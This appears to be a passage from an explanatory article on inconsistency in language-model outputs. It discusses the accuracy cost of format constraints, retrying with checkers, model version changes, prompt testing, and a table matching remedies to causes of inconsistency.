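A format requirement can also make answers worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Blocking lowered accuracy much more in some models. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on mathematics when the prompt asked for the XML data format, and 59.4 points when the software also enforced it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost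 nothing on average.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format in a second step. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, its writing score fell by 6.8 points with one step but only 0.5 points with two. The second step requires another call to the model. Structured output isn't available for every format. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the standard way of describing JSON.

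### Keeping a response that passes a check

Software can also generate several responses and return one that passes a checker. If each try has an independent 60 percent chance of being the right length, as in the earlier sampling example at a temperature of 1, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94 percent. This takes up to three times as much computation.

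Without a checker, the software would have three responses and no way to choose among them. A language model can judge responses when no program can test a requirement, but Fan and Yoon's results show that a small model can easily accept a response that lacks the required content.

Extra tries help much less when failures cluster on particular prompts, as they did in Vasileva's experiment with retries. A checker alone would also accept DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers, so it is safer to use the checker to reject responses that break the rules and then choose the best of the rest by another measure.

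### Changes to the product and tests by the user

A well-tested prompt can stop working when the company changes the model. Using a fixed version prevents this for as long as the company keeps that version available. A developer who stayed with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have avoided the sudden drop in instruction following in June, but would also have missed the improvement in the code GPT-4 wrote.

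Keeping the model the same is not enough for consistency if the rest of the product can change, as it did in the Claude Code case of 2026. If Anthropic had announced its deliberate changes, users would have known when to test their prompts again, but the company couldn't have announced a bug it didn't know about.

Clarifying questions address ambiguity, and could have prevented some of the premature guesses models made on Laban and colleagues' divided requests. But asking too often wastes the time of users whose requests were already clear.

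These cases show what went wrong for users, but they don't measure how much fixed versions, notices or questions would improve trust. Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence from users for a related change, wording explanations to match a model's confidence. This helps users decide which answers to check, although it doesn't make the model more consistent.

Users can test a prompt before relying on it, ideally by trying several wordings on several inputs. Sadrieh looked at the gap between the best and worst wording for individual questions and found that, on average, more than half of it arose because different questions favoured different wordings. The best wording for one input may therefore not be the best for another.

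Clearer prompts help too. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variants, found that prompts with specialist terms and explicit instructions about what to do gave more stable results. A program that rewrote prompts this way reduced variation in the models' output by up to 40.7 percent on programming tasks, though this figure does not measure users' experience.

A few successful tests are weak evidence that a prompt is reliable. A prompt that fails 14 percent of the time would still pass 20 independent tests in a row about 5 percent of the time ($0.86^{20}$). Someone who plans to run a prompt thousands of times needs far more than 20 tests, while someone who will read every reply can manage with fewer.

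### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedies differ mainly in which kind of inconsistency they can reduce:

| Source of inconsistency | Most useful remedies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | A clarifying question, a worked example or a more specific prompt | Takes the user's time |
| Wording | Tests with several wordings and inputs, or training on varied wordings | The model may become consistently wrong |
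| Many requirements | Training with checkers or rubrics, reasoning, or structured output for format rules | Responses can pass the checks and still be poor |
| Variation between tries | Several tries with a checker | Little help when every try fails |
| Changes to the product | Fixed versions and notice of changes | Hidden faults can still affect users |

A remedy for one kind of inconsistency can leave another in place. In the earlier example of writing 4 March 2026 in figures, a format rule that requires two digits, a slash, two digits, a slash and four digits accepts both 04/03/2026 and 03/04/2026. A checker based on that rule also accepts both, however many responses the software generates. Consistency training might teach the model to put the day first under every wording, which would suit British users but be wrong for Americans every time. To get the date right for both, the model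 needs to know which order the user wants.
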